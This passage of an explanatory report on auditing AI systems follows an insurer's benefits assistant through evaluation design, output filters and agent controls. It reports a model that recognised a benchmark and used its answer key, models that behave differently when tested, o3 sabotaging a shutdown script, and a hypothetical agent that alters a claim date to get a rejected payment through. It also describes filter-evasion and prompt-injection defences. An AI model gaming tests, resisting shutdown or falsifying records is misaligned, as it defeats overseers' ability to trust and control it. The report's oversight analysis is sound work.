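Results can also mislead when a system behaves differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Vadlamani and colleagues cite this as an example of how people can engineer benchmark results. A language model may come to respond differently to tests even if no one programmed it to.

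*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, May 2026) collects several cases from AI companies. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. It inferred from the questions' unusual form that they probably came from that benchmark, then found the answer key and used it. In another, Anthropic's researchers looked in models' internal activity for signs that a model represented its situation as a test. They found such signs in about 26 per cent of the problems in a software-engineering benchmark and 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

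A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The best evidence of changed behaviour comes from a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained models to act covertly less often. The training worked in tests, but it also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they inserted such reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore have depended on the models recognising the test.

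Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential (ED) for a behaviour as

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is a model's average score for a behaviour under test-like conditions, and P_D is its average under conditions that resemble ordinary use, with the same tasks and scoring. The ED is P_T minus P_D. An overall average provably cannot reveal this difference. Suppose one model behaves well in every test and badly in all ordinary use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If an evaluator mixes the two conditions equally and reports one score, both models get 50 per cent, although the ED is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Running more tests would not distinguish them unless the evaluator reported the two conditions separately.

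In an example with invented numbers, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and its developer states that the rate in use is at most 10 per cent. Other evidence suggests that test conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points (ED = −0.20). The rate in use is then 0.05 + 0.20, or 25 per cent, so the developer's statement is false even though the model passed the test.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If the benefits assistant answers a physiotherapy question correctly in a test, the test still shows that it can do so. Support for a claim about how often it errs in use is weaker, and a claim that its error rate stays below a limit can turn out to be false, as in the worked example. Because Article 9 of the AI Act involves thresholds, much of the evidence that providers gather under it will support claims of this last type.

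Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure called TRACE. The auditor writes down the exact claim, the model version and the scoring rule, then builds a realistic counterpart for each test. People who don't know which is which try to tell the tests from their counterparts, to find the features that give a test away. The auditor runs the model on both, estimates the difference in results, and removes the suspicious features one at a time to see which ones affect the results. Finally, the auditor rewrites the claim so that it covers only what the evidence supports. If nobody can build a realistic counterpart, the claim about behaviour in use stays undetermined.

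They have so far applied TRACE only to published reports, so its cost and reliability in a real audit are unknown. They give no estimate of the ED for a customer-service chatbot. They consider deception the behaviour most exposed to the effect of a model recognising a test. The effect is probably smaller for wrong denials, because misreading a clause is a mistake rather than something a model would suppress under observation. But even a small difference matters when the limit is so low. If the tested rate were 0.01 per cent and the rate in use were 0.06 per cent, the assistant would produce 120 wrong denials a month.

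Test conditions can also change a model's behaviour when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. Testers usually ask questions such as "Does my plan cover physiotherapy?", but a discouraged member might write "I suppose my plan won't pay for this", and a sycophantic model might agree with her.

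Someone also has to decide what counts as realistic. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that if only the developer decides, the audit could become "compliance theatre" that approves whatever the developer already wanted to say. The insurer has an advantage because it holds its members' recent conversations. It could remove personal details, put some of the members' questions to the assistant through ordinary-looking test accounts, and compare the error rate with that of its formal test set. If the rates clearly differed, the insurer would have reason not to rely on the formal result, whatever the cause of the difference.

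## How well do output filters work, and how are they audited?

Testing can reduce the benefits assistant's failures but will not remove them all. An output filter gives the insurer a second chance to stop a bad reply. Filters also make mistakes, so the insurer has to measure the filter's errors as well as the assistant's.

### Where a filter can sit

An input check examines a member's message before the model replies. The insurer already plans one that detects messages about chest pain and sends fixed text. An input check can't detect a wrong denial, because the question that leads to one is usually ordinary.

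A check can also run inside the model. For each token, the model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by weights learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to get a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on one open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The insurer can't run a probe because the provider's API doesn't return activations.

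An output filter can check the complete reply before it is shown or check the text as it streams onto the screen. Streaming feels faster, but a health plan member may read "Your plan excludes physiotherapy" before the filter reacts. For replies about cover, it is probably better to wait a few seconds for the full check. Anthropic's filters for its Claude Fable models can act before or after the reply starts. If a user has turned off automatic switching to another model, a block pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

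An output check works better if it also sees the question. For example, "No, it doesn't" may be a correct answer or a wrong denial, depending on what was asked. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compared a classifier that judged each reply together with its question against a pair that judged the two separately. Testers trying to defeat the combined version found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the totals were small, with two weaknesses found in the combined version and thirteen in the separate pair. The combined version cost 50 per cent more to run.

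### How a filter decides

The simplest filters apply fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden words. Anyone can read the list and predict what it will block, but the list ignores context. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines a blocklist that removes any text containing any of the sexual terms it lists. On the benefits assistant, such a list could block a question about cover for a sexual health clinic.

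A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each text a score. It can take account of context, but some of its decisions may still resemble those of a word list. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* measured the agreement between each of three classifiers and the blocklist using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.50. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since a text full of sexual terms may well break a classifier's own rules.

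A third method uses a second model to judge whether a text breaks a written policy. The insurer could write "flag any reply that denies cover without naming the exclusion" and revise the wording the same afternoon without retraining the model. Each check takes longer and costs more than one by a small classifier.

The last method uses software to find the relevant policy passages and a model to judge whether the reply follows from them. This is the most promising method for catching wrong denials, which are usually polite, fluent and similar to correct ones. But its accuracy depends on the search. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested a system that checked statements against retrieved evidence, and the system's error rates varied more with the language of the prompt than with the country the statement concerned. The filter should also run its own search, because if the assistant gave a wrong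 denial after its search missed a clause, a filter that reuses the same passages will let the mistake through.

### Choosing a threshold

Someone has to set the score threshold at which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more failures but also blocks more good answers.

Suppose 200 of the assistant's 200,000 monthly conversations contain a harmful reply of some kind, including wrong denials. The filter catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It stops 180 harmful replies, misses 20 and flags 1,998 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

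c·h / (c·h + f·(1 − h))

where h is the share of conversations that are harmful (0.001), c is the catch rate and f is the false-flag rate. The result is 8.3 per cent, or about one flag in twelve. Most flags are wrong because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

The table compares this setting with two others, using invented rates.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
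|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 per cent | 5 per cent | 4 | 9,990 | 1.9 per cent |
| Middle | 90 per cent | 1 per cent | 20 | 1,998 | 8.3 per cent |
| High | 60 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 80 | 200 | 38 per cent |

At one minute per flag, staff need about 36 hours a month for the middle setting and 170 for the low one. They may also start to approve replies out of habit when eleven out of twelve flags are false. Having too few reviewers can undo the benefit of a sensitive filter. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated social media platforms where staff review posts that software flags. With the best public models and as many moderators as platforms report having, moderation prevented only 24.5 per cent of users' exposure to hate speech. The insurer has a far smaller volume, but it should still choose a threshold that produces no more flags than its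 staff can review.

At the middle setting, the filter holds up about eleven harmless replies for each harmful one it stops. If an employee releases a held reply within minutes, the delay does little harm. If the filter only shows a message asking the member to phone, and the office is closed until Monday, she may give up. If one in 100 of the wrongly blocked members went without covered care, that would be 20 people a month, which is the insurer's entire limit for wrong denials.

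A filter that scores messages accurately can still miss harmful ones if its threshold is poorly set. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial filter that screens messages for fraud and abuse. On English messages about gambling harm, the filter gave every harmful message a higher risk score than every harmless one, but it recommended no action on 14.4 per cent of the harmful messages. In that test set, a lower threshold would have caught all of them without flagging any harmless messages.

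Using two filters in sequence can also improve the trade-off. The first check needs little compute and flags many outputs, and a more thorough second check examines only those. Suppose the second check confirms 95 per cent of the insurer's 180 correct flags and clears 90 per cent of the 1,998 false ones. Staff would then have 371 flags to review, 171 of them correct, but missed failures would rise from 20 to 29. The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes, so running the same model twice would help less.

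### A laboratory's published results

Cunningham and colleagues used such a sequence to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every conversation and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier. The 2025 version of the system refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic and increased computation by 23 per cent. The researchers tested the new version in a shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on real traffic without affecting users. It flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic over a month starting on 1 December 2025, and the extra computation it needed was 3.5 per cent of what they measured for the older design. The insurer could use the same method to count false flags before its own filter blocks anything.

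The researchers measured the catch rate on about 7,000 saved exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain weapons information. About 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against the best probe alone, and fewer succeeded when the probe was combined with a small classifier. People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the finished system. They found one serious weakness, but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

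The new design clearly reduced the computation needed, but the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent overstates how much it reduced refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038 and 0.036 per cent, less than the final system.

At a rate of 0.05 per cent, the insurer's filter would flag only 100 conversations a month. The real number would probably be higher, because a wrong denial closely resembles a correct one, while ordinary conversations rarely resemble requests for weapons information. Even Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This doesn't show up in an average over all traffic, because few users make such requests.

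Output filters can be defeated. Expert testers outside Anthropic's bounty programme defeated one of the intermediate designs with substantial effort. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Anthropic therefore sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

### Independent comparisons

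*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on eight subjects, including finance, law and human resources. In finance, which covered risks such as fraud and insider trading, the filters caught between 0 and 86 per cent of harmful cases. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the harmful finance cases and 12.7 per cent of harmful social media messages. Meta's Llama Guard improved on misinformation between its first and fourth versions, with its score rising from 0.045 to 0.692, but the fourth version scored lower on hate speech than the third. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company.

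These are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful cases a filter catches with the share of its flags that are right. A useless filter can still get a respectable F1 score. Kang and colleagues report that a small version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 score than a version eight times its size, and conclude that larger filters are not always better. But the small version caught only about 45 per cent of harmful finance cases, and about half of its flags were right. Half of the test cases were harmful, so flagging the same number of cases at random would have given much the same result.

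Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the problem in *BabelSafe*, which tested 11 existing filters in 13 language settings. They also built a new filter, BabelGuard, so they had an interest in the outcome. The table gives results for five filters on plainly worded questions and on models' responses.

| Filter | Harmful questions caught | Safe questions flagged | Harmful responses caught | Safe responses flagged |
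|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 27% | 44% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, small version | 46% | 46% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 6% | 49% | 0% |

The small Llama Guard flagged safe and harmful texts equally often, so its flags were no help in telling them apart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks a text against a written rule, caught nearly all the harmful questions but also flagged more than a quarter of the safe ones. Output filters check responses, and every filter caught less than half of the harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues deliberately made these responses borderline, so ordinary harmful responses may be easier to catch. They also took their rules from AI regulations, which general filters were not designed to enforce.

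Tuzhykov's results for Tuteliq Detect look much better. It caught between 84.9 and 94.1 per cent of harmful English messages, depending on the category, and flagged at most 4.3 per cent of harmless ones. In three of the six categories it flagged no harmless messages, but each category had only about 115 of them in English, so the true false-flag rate in those three could be as high as 3.2 per cent. At that rate, the insurer would wrongly flag about 6,400 conversations a month.

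The catch rate was 95.1 per cent for messages from the person doing harm but 63.6 per cent for reports by a third party, which Tuzhykov sent without the settings that the service offers for such reports. The insurer should therefore include in its tests messages from people writing on someone else's behalf, such as a daughter asking about her mother's plan. Language models wrote all of Tuzhykov's test messages, which may have made the test too easy. The catch rate fell to 67.9 per cent on a small set of messages from a model family that he otherwise left out. An outside company, ImproveIT Solutions, commissioned the study.

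Filters often do worse outside English. In *CultureGuard* (2025), a filter trained on English had an average F1 score of about 64 out of 100 across several languages, while versions trained on multilingual data scored between 82 and 85. *Bielik Guard* (2026), from the makers of a Polish filter, reports that competing multilingual filters wrongly flagged 16 to 17 per cent of Polish prompts from real users. Tuteliq Detect, however, caught harmful messages in Ukrainian at least as often as in English. The insurer therefore needs to test its filter in each language its members use.

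Training data can also change the false-flag rate. *TWGuard* (2026) compared versions of a filter trained on different mixtures of harmful and harmless texts. The version trained on data with harmful examples about as rare as they are in practice flagged 0.2 per cent of harmless texts, compared with 1.7 per cent for one trained on a balanced mixture. For the insurer, the difference would be about 3,000 wrongly flagged conversations a month.

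### How to audit a filter

An auditor would start by checking that the filter is on for every route to the model. Members may reach the assistant through the app, the website or a telephone line, and staff may have their own version. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how providers build their filters in different ways. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers, Amazon sells a configurable layer, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. OpenAI's moderation service is a separate endpoint that the customer's software has to call, so any route where the developer forgets the call has no such filter. The auditor can compare the number of model replies on the provider's bill with the number of filter decisions in the log. If the bill includes 210,000 replies and the log has 200,000 decisions, some route may be bypassing the filter. The auditor can also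 test each route by sending a harmless phrase that the filter has been set to flag.

The auditor should next test the filter's design on labelled cases. Pairs that differ in one detail are especially useful, such as a correct denial and a wrong one that cites the same exclusion but overlooks its exception. If the filter catches 90 per cent of 300 harmful cases, its true catch rate is plausibly between 86 and 93 per cent. Measuring the false-flag rate takes many more cases, because a change of half a percentage point alters the number of wrongly flagged conversations by 1,000 a month. The auditor should also run each case several times, because decisions can vary between runs. Three runs of the same version of Tuteliq Detect gave different decisions on 3.2 per cent of cases.

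The labels in the test data need checking too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) found that many harmless texts in an English benchmark were labelled as harmful, which made filters appear to miss more harmful text than they did. In *BabelSafe*, people agreed with the labels only 81.6 per cent of the time on average. For the benefits assistant, claims staff can settle most labelling questions by reading the policy.

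A design test doesn't show that the filter worked all year, so the auditor also samples real decisions from every month of the audit period. A sample of flagged conversations shows what share of flags were right. Missed failures are much harder to find. At the middle setting, only 20 of the 197,822 unflagged conversations are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. The auditor could concentrate on unflagged denials, conversations that scored just below the threshold, and complaints. An auditor who skips the unflagged conversations can't measure the catch rate. *Bielik Guard* could not report one for real traffic because it labelled only texts that at least one filter had flagged.

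The sample should also be large enough to compare groups of members. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes an audit of a video filter that compares false flags by language in the logged decisions, then traces any gap to where it begins in the system. Its test set had 200 safe videos: 142 in Vietnamese, 46 in English and 12 in no language the software could identify. In a group of 12, one false flag changes the rate by more than eight percentage points.

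Changes to the filter's threshold or rules should get a separate review, because someone under pressure from complaints can quietly loosen a filter. The record of each change should name the approver, give the reason, and include both error rates before and after. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a large change of this kind. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable one. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, which cut diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests. It also checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content, but it published no catch rate for either version. An auditor would ask for both catch rates, since diversions would also fall if the filter got worse at catching harmful requests.

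An earlier change to the same model made its filtering stricter. In June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks one reported way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards in over 99 per cent of cases, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless coding requests. A supplier can also change a filter without the customer doing anything. Tuteliq released new versions almost daily during Tuzhykov's study, so the insurer should log which filter version was used for each decision.

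Finally, the auditor should check what happens when the filter stops responding. The software can send replies unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or hold them all back, which is failing closed. If the insurer's filter failed open for nine days, about 58 harmful replies would reach members in that time, compared with 20 in a normal month. Failing closed prevents this but leaves every member without an answer, so the fixed text for urgent messages has to work without the filter. The auditor can switch the filter off in a test copy of the system, see whether the system fails open or closed, and time how long it takes for someone to notice.

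### Twenty mechanisms for governing models in use

In September 2026, Ansari published a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing models at inference time, including output filters. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens. Seven verify claims, such as which model produced an output. The other seven enforce limits, and include filters, usage caps and restrictions on an agent's actions. Ansari rates fifteen as currently deployable, meaning that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially. Ansari rates two others as near-term, two as needing further research and one as speculative.

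A deployable mechanism is not necessarily effective. Ansari separately rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles (developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model). Ansari rated output filtering adequate against two of them (users and deployers, both with few resources), partly adequate against five and inadequate against five.

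No mechanism was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Seventeen were inadequate, and three gave partial protection: secure hardware that can prove what software it ran, cryptographic signatures on a model's tool use, and usage caps. Most of the mechanisms depend on the deployer's cooperation, and a state that runs a model on its own computers can remove the filter.

These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness ratings of seven mechanisms and agreed on five. Kappa was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less, and 0.53 when all counted equally. The second rater did not check the ratings of how well mechanisms work against adversaries. For filters, the conclusion about states hardly depends on the ratings, because anyone who controls the whole system can switch its filter off. The taxonomy is less informative about wrong denials,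 which occur without an adversary.

### Do filters hide faults?

Critics can argue that a filter hides a fault without fixing its cause. For example, a filter might block a chatbot's false statement that the German court reporter committed the crimes he covered. If the model learned that link in training, the filter does not remove it, and the statement may still get through in Polish or in answer to a differently worded question. Barberá and Popa-Fabre warn that people may struggle to find out when a system has used their data, let alone correct it.

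Filters can also make a model harder to measure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself on a test called Agents' Last Exam. Its filters diverted some tasks to an older model, which passed 17.6 per cent, so the combined score of 22.0 per cent does not measure either model alone. Testing without the filters would not fully solve the problem, because the public cannot use the unfiltered version.

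The strongest argument for filters is that the insurer often has no better remedy. It cannot retrain the provider's model, but a filter can start working within days of someone finding a fault. Waiting for the fault to be fixed also has drawbacks, as Anthropic argued when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter so that people could use the model for other subjects.

The criticism applies to organisations that count only what gets past the filter. If harmful replies doubled from 200 to 400 a month and the filter still caught 90 per cent, members would receive 40 instead of 20. Few of them would complain, so the insurer might not notice. The filter's records would show the change much more clearly, because confirmed catches would rise from 180 to 360. Staff can also sort those catches by cause. If 60 of them involve the same badly scanned page, replacing it would prevent further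 errors of that kind, including ones the filter would have missed.

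## What changes when the model can take actions?

So far the benefits assistant has only written replies, and an output filter can check each one before a member sees it. Suppose the insurer now lets the assistant correct claims and pay members. It becomes an AI agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal.

An agent runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as "file a claim" or "issue a payment". The model may first write a plan. It then writes a request that names one tool and the values to use, such as a member number and an amount. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model reads the result and chooses the next step, and the loop continues until the model writes a final reply or reaches a step limit. Because the model produces only text, ordinary software has to carry out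 every action and can block it.

Errors add up over the loop. If each of seven steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, 6.8 per cent of tasks contain at least one error. Ansari argues that an agent's capability depends as much on the surrounding software as on the model, although the legal thresholds for the largest models are based only on the computation used in training. An insurer that assessed the assistant before it had tools therefore has to assess it again, even if the model is the same.

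### Seven steps that the rules allow

A member uploads a $420 invoice for physiotherapy received on 24 February and asks the assistant to get it paid, but the member's plan began on 1 March and does not cover earlier treatment.

| Step | What the assistant does | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the invoice | Members may upload invoices |
| 2 | Files the claim, which the claims system rejects because the treatment came before the plan began | The assistant may file claims |
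| 3 | Searches the staff manual and finds that mistyped dates often cause rejections | It may read the manual |
| 4 | Changes the treatment date to 24 March | It may correct typing errors |
| 5 | Files the claim again, and the system accepts it | It may refile corrected claims |
| 6 | Pays the member $420 | It may pay up to $500 |
| 7 | Tells her that the insurer has paid her claim | The statement is true |

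Nobody attacked the system. An output filter would pass the final reply, and a check on each action separately would pass all seven. Even step 4 would be right if the invoice gave the later date. A reviewer can find the fault only by comparing step 4 with the invoice and with the rejection just before it.

### Identity and permissions

The insurer should give the agent its own account, which no employee or other program shares. If the agent used the claims department's account, the records would not show whether a person or the agent had changed the date. An auditor can pick 40 payments and try to trace each one to an agent, a version and a member's request. The auditor can also list every credential the agent holds and check that each has a named owner.

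Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. To answer questions about cover, the assistant needs to read policy documents but doesn't need the payment tool. When it handles a claim, it should have access to that member's record and no other. The model may not follow a line in its hidden instructions telling it never to open another member's record, so the claims system has to enforce that limit. To test this, the auditor should bypass the model, send forbidden requests to the claims system from a test copy of the assistant's account, and confirm that the system refuses them. Comparing the permissions granted with those used in the past 90 days will show which ones the insurer can remove.

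Intruders who get hold of an internal AI tool can use it to take over other systems, as happened in the theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. On 30 October 2026, Binance's *Security Incident Update* put the loss at about $6.3 billion and pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. Binance published a fuller report four days later. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers had spent five months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October, they used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they began the theft using stolen credentials.

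Using the AI tool was one of many steps in the attack. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that it was the only new step and that the others needed no AI. The attackers might have succeeded without the tool. But the case is relevant to how a company sets up an agent's identity. If an agent works with an employee's own access, anyone who takes over the employee's computer gains whatever the agent can reach, and the records attribute everything to the employee. Credentials that expire within hours would narrow a nine-day gap like this one, unless the intruder could renew them. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials.

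### Limits on amounts and recipients

A limit on each payment does not limit the total. Suppose the assistant normally makes 6,000 payments a month, averaging $150 each, or about $30,000 a day in total. If a fault made it pay $499 every second, the insurer would lose about $1.8 million in an hour without any payment exceeding the $500 limit. A daily cap of $60,000 would stop the payments after two minutes.

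The insurer could also restrict where payments go, for example to bank accounts that have been on a member's record for at least 30 days. Without this rule, someone who got into a member's account could ask the assistant to change the bank details and then pay a claim, and the assistant would have permission to do both.

These limits belong in the payment system, where the agent cannot edit them. An auditor can test them by trying to pay $501, splitting a large claim into several small ones, and sending many requests at once, since software that checks a running total too slowly may let them all through. The auditor should also find out who can raise the limits and whether one person can do it alone.

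### Rules over sequences

The insurer could prevent the false date by adding a rule that the assistant may not change a field after the claims system has rejected a claim because of it. To enforce this rule, the software has to keep a record of earlier steps and tie it to the invoice. If the record is tied to the claim number instead, the assistant can withdraw the claim and file a new one with a different date. An auditor can look for such gaps by trying the same steps in another order, across two conversations, or through a second agent.

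The rule creates more work for staff. Suppose the claims system rejects 300 of the assistant's claims a month because of a date, and 200 of those dates are typing errors. Staff now have to handle all 300, which takes 25 hours a month at five minutes each.

Researchers have measured this kind of drawback in CaMeL, a system meant to stop instructions hidden in documents from taking control of an agent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts values such as an amount or a date. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against written rules. If the insurer's rule were "pay only to an account taken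 from the member's record", the software would refuse to use an account number from an uploaded invoice, however persuasive the text around it.

On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with provable security. The same kind of agent without the defence completed 84 per cent, so the defence reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth. If the assistant could no longer complete a twelfth of its 6,000 monthly payments, staff would have 500 more to handle.

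The guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written. The software would have missed the false date, which came from the agent's own reasoning and not from a hostile document, unless the insurer had also added the rule about rejected fields. A dishonest invoice could still mislead the second model about the amount. But the experiment shows that software can enforce rules on an agent without making it useless or relying on the model to recognise an attack.

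### Do human approvers notice errors?

Some actions are hard to undo, such as making a large payment or sending a letter that ends someone's insurance cover. The usual control is to make the agent wait for a person's approval. This works only if the person notices when something is wrong, and several studies suggest that people are less likely to notice problems when requests are frequent and errors are rare.

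The figure closest to the insurer's case comes from programming, where users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 per cent of the requests it shows them, according to *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most of those actions were presumably harmless, so the figure does not show how many errors people missed. Anthropic regarded approval fatigue as a problem and built an automated check to take over some of the decisions. The check missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so it is not a complete substitute for a person.

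Medicine offers evidence about frequency. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied the reminders that software shows to doctors during appointments. Doctors became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each extra one in the same appointment. Some of the reminders they dismissed may have been useless, so the acceptance rate, too, is only an indirect measure of attention.

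In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers in a laboratory experiment to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

Reading a claim is a different task from searching a picture, but the rates give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose 60 of the assistant's 6,000 monthly payments are wrong. If staff review every payment before it goes out, errors make up 1 per cent of what they see, and at the laboratory rate they would miss 18. Suppose instead that software picks out the 600 riskiest payments, which include 48 of the 60 errors. Staff would miss about 8 of those, and the other 12 would go through without review, so the insurer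 would make about 20 wrong payments. That is nearly the same number with a tenth as many reviews, and staff could use the time saved to read each request properly.

The information shown to the approver matters as much as the number of requests. A request such as "Pay $420 for physiotherapy on 24 March?" looks correct, and the approver can catch the false date only if the screen also shows the invoice and the earlier rejection. A short delay during which staff can reverse an approval may also help. In later experiments, people who could go back and correct their last answer missed fewer rare objects, although they still missed many of the harder ones. The insurer could hold approved payments for an hour so that staff can recall one.

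An auditor might begin with the override rate, the share of requests that approvers refuse. A fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent could mean the agent has improved or approvers have stopped reading the requests. To tell which, the auditor can plant known errors among the requests. If approvers catch 40 out of 50, their true catch rate is plausibly between 67 and 89 per cent. The auditor should also check that the software pays exactly what the approver agreed to, because approval offers no protection if the agent can change the amount afterwards.

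### When nobody reviews the agent's work

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs, had no effective review of the documents its AI agents wrote. In October 2025, the owner told visiting inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that she used the agents to help the company comply with FDA rules. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures and the master records that govern how a factory makes each product. The FDA found in its April 2026 warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), that the company had broken the law by failing to review those documents.

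The inspectors also found that Purolea had never validated its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably produces what it should. The owner said she hadn't known the law required this, because the AI agent never told her. A careful reading of the documents might not have exposed the gap, since an approver sees what the agent proposes and not what it leaves out. The approver needs a separate list of what the law requires. Similarly, staff who approve payments will never see a valid claim that the benefits assistant failed to file.

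Besides the problems with the agents, the inspectors found insects and filth in the factory, and drugs that the company had released without testing for microbes. The letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The letter is good evidence of what the FDA expects, but only weak evidence of how often agents cause such failures.

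If the company resumes making drugs with AI's help, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. That could take a lot of time. Saram Consulting's *How Auditors Are Tackling AI in Life Sciences* (2026) describes a similar burden on Britain's medicines regulator, which spent more than 20 hours, instead of the usual four or so, reviewing a 90-page AI-written response to an inspection finding. Saram sells AI compliance tools, so it has an interest in stressing the problem.

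### Stopping a task midway

The insurer also needs to be able to stop the agent while it is working. A stop that depends on the model's cooperation is unsafe. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The reliable method is to cancel the agent's credentials, because the claims and payment systems then refuse its requests whatever the model writes.

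People may also react too slowly. Constantin reports that the Binance thieves emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes. An agent that makes one tool call every two seconds will make 150 calls in the five minutes it might take an employee to notice a problem and find the right button. The insurer therefore needs automatic triggers as well, such as the daily cap or a sudden rise in changed dates.

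Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave errors in the records. If the insurer stops the assistant just after step 4, the false date stays in the claim, and the next employee may trust it. The software should keep the old value of every field the agent changes so that staff can restore it. An auditor can test all this by starting 20 tasks in a test copy of the system, stopping them at random points, timing how long the last action takes to arrive after each stop, and checking the state of the records.

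### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, Singapore launched one of the first official guides to these controls, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, written by its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework has four parts: assess and bound the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. Bounding the risks includes limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

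IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously review everything an agent does. According to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*, it recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and suggests auditing that oversight with measures such as override rates. The May 2026 update added practices for systems of several agents, agents from other companies, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much (summarised in Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). IMDA's framework is the most useful of the official documents for the insurer, although it leaves the insurer to decide how many errors an approver may miss.

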